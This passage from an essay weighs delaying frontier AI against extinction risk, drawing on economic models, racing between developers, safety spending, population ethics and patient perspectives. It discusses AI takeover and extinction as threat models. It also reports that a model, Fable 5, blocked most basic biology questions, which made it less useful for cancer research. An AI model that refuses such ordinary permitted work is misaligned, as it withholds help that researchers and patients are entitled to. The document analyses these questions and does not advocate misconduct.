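| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1 | 3% | 45% |
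| Jones | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long | 2 | −0.45% | 91% |
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life | – | none | 97% |

Changing Jones's inputs one at a time raises the limit from 4.9% to Bostrom's 97%. The limit rises to 29% if life expectancy doubles, and to 50% if life expectancy reaches 1,400 years. If the planner also stops discounting, the limit is 93%. Replacing Jones's present death rate of 1% a year with Bostrom's 2.5% then gives 97%. Faster growth adds almost nothing by that stage.

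A lower discount rate can reduce or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI also extends lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't extend lives, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

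Jones's 91% limit depends on holding the birth rate constant, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans then only doubles the population, and the limit without discounting is 50%. That is still a huge risk, but the drop from 91% shows how much of the higher figure comes from counting the extra people.

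The discount rate may depend on the risk of extinction. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner derive discounting from the chance of dying, either individually or through human extinction. In their model, people who think extinction is likely give the future less weight, so they have less reason to prevent extinction.

### Growth as a way out of danger

Jones treats a world without advanced AI as safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that stagnation is also risky if dangerous technologies already exist. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

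The argument goes back to a 2019 draft in which Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", when people can destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give two reasons why faster growth could help.

One way faster growth can reduce extinction risk is by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose a dangerous stage lasts a century and carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, for a total risk of 9.5%. If growth is twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the total risk is 4.9%. This helps only if a safer stage follows, because if the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any rate of growth.

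The second is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety. As consumption rises, an extra dollar matters less and survival matters more, so a sensible government spends more on protection. Like some kinds of pollution, risk may therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows.

This argument probably does not apply to a frontier AI pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that all technologies speed up together, including defences such as vaccines, and warn that speeding up only the dangerous ones can increase the total risk. Their first reason also fails for a step risk such as launching superintelligence, because faster development only brings the launch forward.

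The philosopher David Thorstad raised another objection, reported in *Summary: High risk, low reward*. In Aschenbrenner's original model, consumption drives the risk, so a society can make itself safer by consuming less. Thorstad thought new technology was the more likely source of the worst dangers. The 2024 version links risk to the level of technology, but still assumes that people can lower the risk by giving up consumption.

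A comment under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* relays the researcher Carl Shulman's more basic criticism that the model treats safety policy as one decision by the whole world, whereas real governments and companies may each leave the sacrifice to others.

### Competition between developers

Shulman's criticism also applies to Jones's planner, who can refuse to launch at a 5% risk. If a company refuses, a competitor may launch instead.

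*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on a company's choice between deploying and waiting. The catastrophe would kill everyone whichever company caused it, so each company faces the same expected loss whether it deploys or waits. This holds only if a company's restraint would leave the risk unchanged.

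In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies can reduce the danger by slowing down. Two companies choose how fast to advance their AI while safety research progresses at a fixed speed, and the danger grows as the AI gets further ahead of the research. The companies may race forever if the danger is low, but not if it is high enough. Faster safety progress makes them more likely to pace themselves, although they may still race when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. Fudenberg and Koh also find, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their models can do. Rules that make companies disclose their models' capabilities could therefore support a slowdown while causing little delay themselves.

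Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to deploy AI, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks. If so, a calculation based on the average person's caution would not predict their decisions.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, also considers paying for safety research, which might lower the risk without making patients wait. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the example of Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality of about 0.3%, though he doubts this was the ideal amount. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

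The baseline case in Jones's March 2025 draft has a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. For this case, the draft recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The recommendation averaged 8.1%, and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the baseline recommendation to 29.5%.

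The baseline recommendation seems too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones treats a person's remaining life at that point as worth about 120 years of income, so the reduction is worth only 0.4 years of GDP. The draft appears to measure income by the decade and the value of life by the year. In consistent units, the baseline case justifies no spending, and 15.8% is right for a risk of 10% instead of 1%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

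Jones's opening calculation does not have this problem. Spending 1% of American GDP for one year costs about $850 per person. At $10 million per life, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.0085 percentage points. If AI would avert half of all deaths, a one-year delay would need to lower the probability by 0.61 points, about 70 times as much. The spending would total nearly $300 billion, which by Broughel and Viscusi's conversion would cause about 2,700 deaths through lost income, far fewer than a year's delay to major cures would cause.

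Growiec and Prettner ask how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk. If a takeover by AI carries a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would permanently give up at least 10% of consumption, even under logarithmic utility. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 25%. That loss would leave people consuming about as much as if AI's growth had arrived one year later, so a planner who cared only about consumption and survival would also accept roughly a one-year delay to eliminate the risk.

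Growiec and Prettner say society should pay the 10% of consumption even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates, below 0.01%. But their two 1% risks apply only after a takeover, and they illustrate LeCun's view with a 0.5% chance of takeover. Someone who holds that view should therefore pay well under 1% of consumption.

Actual spending has been very small by comparison. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates of $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment in 2022, though both numbers have surely grown. Shulman and Thornley conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without special weight on future people.

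Safety spending also does less harm than a slowdown if safety research turns out to be useless. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a rule that slows development by cutting capabilities research to about 8% of a company's computing power. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In that case, the risk doesn't change if the company takes computing power for safety only from what it uses to serve customers.

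If safety research works, money and time can complement each other. In the paper's main scenario, a company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then develops AI at the original pace while still using its spare computing power for safety. Even if the research is about a third less productive than the paper's central assumption, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. The company's customers, including any hospitals that use its models, lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and get no services until development is complete, after 30 months.

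Jones suggests paying for safety research with a tax on AI chips. A tax large enough to raise hundreds of billions of dollars would probably also slow AI, and the deaths from that delay would count against the tax.

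## Whose lives count, and whether delay is killing

The break-even calculation counts only people now alive, and it treats a death that was not prevented because of a delay as equal to a death that an AI caused. Both are moral choices, and they affect how much a delay must reduce risk to break even.

### A delay measured in possible lives

The best-known argument for putting future generations first is in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) by Bostrom, who later calculated launch dates for people now alive. He pointed out that stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. He took our supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers powered by the stars could run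 simulated human minds, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second.

At the lower rate, a one-year delay forfeits more than 10²⁰ possible lives, which makes the 62 million people who die in a year look negligible. So the numbers first appear to be a case for rushing. But a delay loses only a thin slice of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last *T* years and each year is worth about the same, a delay breaks even when

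*fall in extinction risk* = *years of delay* ÷ *T*.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts just one billion, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's own figure is over ten million. He concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed.

Many people hold a view between this impersonal one and the view that only existing people count. Suppose the loss of all later generations would be *F* times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Extinction is then 1 + *F* times as bad as in the break-even calculation, so the required reduction in risk is divided by 1 + *F*. The table is for a one-year delay, assuming AI would avert half of all deaths.

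| Weight given to future generations | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 points |
| As much as everyone now alive | 0.19 points |
| Ten times as much | 0.034 points |
| Every possible life equally, for a billion years | 0.0000001 points |

Someone can favor more patience than the graveyard argument suggests without accepting Bostrom's trillions of future lives. Caring about all later generations together as much as about the people now alive is a modest commitment, and it halves the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a delay.

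Counting future people doesn't favour every delay, though. A permanent ban would prevent most of the future lives that extinction would, unless people could settle the stars without advanced AI. A pause that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the chance of a permanent ban by one point could therefore gain almost nothing.

Grace calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it. On the impersonal view, she is right if over-regulation only delays AI, and she thinks a very long stop is unlikely. But the stakes are not minuscule for people now alive, because a five-year slowdown would cause 155 million deaths if AI would avert half of all deaths.

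### Objections to counting possible people

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a supporter of faster AI, replies to Bostrom. The writer argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years when housing experts still disagree about the next twenty. Yet the writer accepts Bostrom's reasoning for an asteroid that would wipe out complex life for good, and extinction is at least one effect on the far future that people can predict.

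The writer distinguishes the two cases because an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and might build its own civilisation and spread through the galaxy. The catastrophe would then kill the eight billion people now alive, but intelligent life would still have its long future.

How much this helps depends on whether the AIs' civilisation would be worth as much as a human one. Bostrom has described one fear as "a Disneyland without children", a dazzling world in which nobody is conscious. The writer thinks this fear rests on a confusion about consciousness. But if there is a one in ten chance that the AIs would feel nothing, and their future would otherwise be exactly as good as ours, a tenth of Bostrom's loss remains. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then still be worth a million years of delay. The objection succeeds only if you are almost certain that nothing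 of value would be lost, or expect the AIs' future to be better than the human one.

The writer's demand that a delay change the outcome permanently is easier to defend. If AI is going to replace people anyway, postponing that by a decade gains almost nothing on Bostrom's scale.

The writer would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both answers agree with the break-even calculation for people now alive, as long as AI would avert more than about 13% of deaths. (The writer expects nearly a billion people to die of disease and old age during that decade, but at today's rate only about 620 million people would die of all causes.)

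In the discussion under Bostrom's 2026 paper, one commenter objected that counting 10²³ possible people turns billions of living people into a rounding error, and called this a ghastly moral stance. That is a fair complaint against someone who would let 31 million people die to make extinction less likely by one part in a billion, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants a delay because AI might well kill people alive today. If a one-year delay would lower the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, it would be justified whether we count possible people or only living ones.

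### Objections to leaving them out

The person-affecting view excludes most future people because a large policy changes who is born. Delaying AI by a year changes when people meet and have children, so a world with the delay will soon contain different children from a world without it. Bostrom explains in a footnote that, on this view, what happens to people who would exist in only one of these worlds gives no reason to prefer either.

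He had already worked out in 2003 what this view implies about speed. If nobody now alive would live to enjoy a settled galaxy, extinction would cut about 40 years from each person's life. That puts it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is very important but doesn't override everything else. If some people now alive might live that long, extinction would cost them an enormous future, but so would dying of old age before it arrived, so people would have to balance speed against safety. His 2026 life-expectancy model does this, and its advice differs from the 2003 paper's because the two papers count different people.

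Critics discussing the later paper thought the person-affecting view was a poor basis for public decisions. One asked how a politician would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. On a strict person-affecting view this is no great loss, but almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. The same critic argued that if earlier generations had followed this view, they would have gambled everything on the faintest chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

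Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible people equally. They spend much more on comforts for today's population than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave debts to their successors. Another commenter cited a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. This is good evidence that people care less about the future than *Astronomical Waste* requires. But the strict person-affecting view requires them not to care at all, and very few people are indifferent to whether humanity continues. Most people's values probably belong in the middle rows of the table.

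### Whether delay is a form of murder

Andreessen called preventable deaths from slower AI "murder". *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode critical of the AI race, gives a milder version of the accusation, that if AI really can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is "essentially letting people die". The guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, disputes the promise of a cure. Even if the cure were certain, the two accusations would differ, because many people think that killing is worse than letting die.

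The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that if doing harm is no worse than allowing it, nobody should object to bombing civilians whenever that would lower a war's total death toll, and the failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles should cause an outcry. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, see no moral difference between doing and allowing harm, but nearly all their opponents do. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, James Rachels denied that killing is worse than letting die, and warned that people's intuitions about this may reflect only prejudice or selfishness.

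Philosophers often test the question with a pair of cases that differ in only one way. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, describes two men who want their wives dead. Alfred puts cleaning fluid in his wife's coffee. Bert's wife puts it in her own coffee by mistake, and Bert, who has the antidote, does not give it to her. Bert seems about as wicked as Alfred, and some philosophers conclude that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

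Even if they are right, "murder" is the wrong word for a pause. Bert is like a murderer because he wants his wife to die, whereas supporters of a pause don't want anyone to die of cancer. The equivalence would also apply to Andreessen. If delaying a cure kills patients, then defeating a safety rule kills everyone who dies in a catastrophe the rule would have prevented, and buying a second house kills the children the money could have saved through vaccination. An accusation this broad doesn't help anyone decide how fast to develop AI.

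A commenter under Bostrom's paper went further and denied that people who slow down science harm patients at all. The commenter argued that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose chemicals made her ill, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure, or an agency that refused the scientist a grant. In the commenter's view, nobody has a right to a scientist's work unless the public has already paid for it, and most people would say that the disease killed the patient.

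A supporter of faster AI replied that declining to help differs from stopping others from helping. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, the gunman has harmed the patient. By the same reasoning, a government harms patients when it forcibly prevents companies from speeding up medicine. The commenter answered that the use of force does not determine whether patients are harmed. A surgeon who chooses to walk out in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, whereas someone who forces a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist but not the people she might have cured. On this account, the harm depends on whether the patient already had a claim to the treatment.

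The gunman comparison fits some rules well. Once a trial has shown that a drug like timolol works, a company wants to sell it and patients want to take it, so a ban blocks a rescue that is ready to happen. A rule that kept hospitals from using effective cancer software would be similar. A limit on training frontier models is much further removed from any patient, because the treatment it might delay doesn't exist yet, and many other people would have to discover, test and pay for it before it saved anyone. Such a limit is more like an order to close an unsafe laboratory whose next project might have led to a drug.

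The reason for the rule matters too. Suppose the surgeon's equipment might explode and kill everyone in the hospital, so police stop the operation until engineers have checked it. The police leave the patient in danger, but few people would call them murderers. They would deserve blame if they had no good reason to expect an explosion, so the moral question depends on the size of the risk.

The distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one can still affect how much a delay must reduce risk to be justified. Someone who thinks causing a death is twice as bad would require only half the reduction. This reasoning applies to a developer, who might kill everyone by launching but would only fail to save people by waiting. It applies less well to a legislator, because permitting a launch isn't killing either. Legislators have to choose between blocking a possible rescue and failing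 to stop a possible killing.

### Who gains from an early launch

Bostrom points out that the best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from speed than people who are young and secure. On his assumptions, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about the same chance of dying this year as she would after a successful launch, so waiting a year barely reduces her life expectancy. A patient with an even chance of dying this year should prefer an immediate launch at any risk of death below 50%, even if the launch would be perfectly safe a year later. But if new treatments still need years of trials, the patient will probably die no matter when the launch happens.

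Many philosophers and economists think society should give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch than his main models do, because the worst-off have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or sick cannot wait for better odds. He considers whether poor countries are an exception, since their populations are younger and might have more time. Their youth narrows the gap with rich countries in average remaining years but does not close it, because life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest.

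The result also depends on how age affects who counts as badly off. If people with few years left count as badly off, the old get extra weight, which favours speed. If it is people who have lived few years so far, the young get extra weight, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects ranking people by years already lived. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to fifty. The ten-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just because she has lived less.

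He gives more attention to the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy. On this view, dying at forty is a great misfortune, but living to 500 is not much better than living to seventy. An early launch would risk the lives of young people who have not yet had their seventy years, so the best date would be significantly later.

Bostrom thinks people find this view appealing because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value staying alive, but someone who holds the full-cup view could accept that and still think it unfair to risk a child's first seventy years to give an eighty-year-old another century.

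The argument from poverty also depends on the benefits reaching the poor. Bostrom leaves that question out of his paper, though he notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that participants in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. If poor countries received the new treatments twenty years late, their people would immediately bear the full risk of an early launch, and many would die before they benefited.

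### Consent to a shared risk

Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for a chance at a cure. Nobody has asked the families and countrymen either. Yudkowsky and Soares are harshest about people who privately admit they would risk every life on the planet for a small chance at their own immortality.

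Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. People do impose risks on one another without asking permission. Traffic, for example, kills roughly one American in 9,000 each year. But that risk is thousands of times smaller than Irving's estimate, most of the people who bear it also use cars, and voters can change the rules.

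Consent cannot require everyone to agree, because waiting would fail that test too. A dying patient who would take the gamble has not agreed to wait. The objection makes more sense as a complaint that a handful of companies currently make the decision. Some of their own leaders are uneasy about this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

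Giving the decision to elected governments would answer much of this complaint, but it wouldn't settle when to launch. Legislators might listen to old and sick voters and decide to hurry. Even then, a decision by the United States alone would impose the risk on the other 96% of humanity, who have no vote there.

### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, might benefit greatly from a cure for cancer and still wants AI to slow down. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she writes that she learned by age 20 that she carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. She was 35 when she wrote the essay, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. The risk of breast cancer for carriers rises to one in four by age 40. Amodei was her mentor when she began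 studying how AI could detect cancer, yet she finds herself hoping that the next models will be late or disappointing.

Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI does best in fields such as chess, where it can practise endlessly and get exact feedback. Data on cancer are finite, and researchers aren't allowed to experiment freely on patients. She also thinks researchers haven't made full use of the AI they already have, including AlphaFold and programs that read medical images.

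Her other reason is that institutions are not ready for stronger models. Anthropic feared that people would use its Fable 5 model to make bioweapons, so at first it blocked most basic questions about biology. Days later, it shut the model down entirely in response to the government's ban on foreign users. This supports her point, but the block on biology questions also made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models, which is a small example of the harm at issue in the graveyard argument.

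Some supporters of faster AI development expect less from existing tools than Pierson does. In the comments under *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, its writer predicts that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general AI agents that can replace workers in many jobs. Medicine depends on whole industries, and more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed large plants for making liquid helium. The example also supports Pierson's doubts about a quick cure, since even very capable agents would need time to build those industries.

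Another answer is that Pierson can accept the risk only for herself. A commenter under Bostrom's paper imagined having cancer and argued that anyone who kept a cure from being developed in time would have harmed him. Surgery has already lowered Pierson's risk, while someone whose cancer has spread may have no time to wait. Her essay shows that a person with much to gain can reasonably prefer delay, but not that most patients would.

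Her doubts about a cure also make her choice easier than the title suggests, because she gives up little by delaying if a cure is decades away. She says she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would wait longer for medical gains if that gave society more time to deal with the effects on work, inequality, surveillance, warfare and people's sense of meaning. Apart from warfare, most of these harms would not show up in a count of lives. They might justify a delay even if it saved nobody from extinction, but someone who shares Amodei's expectations for medicine would have to weigh them against tens of millions of deaths for each year of delay.
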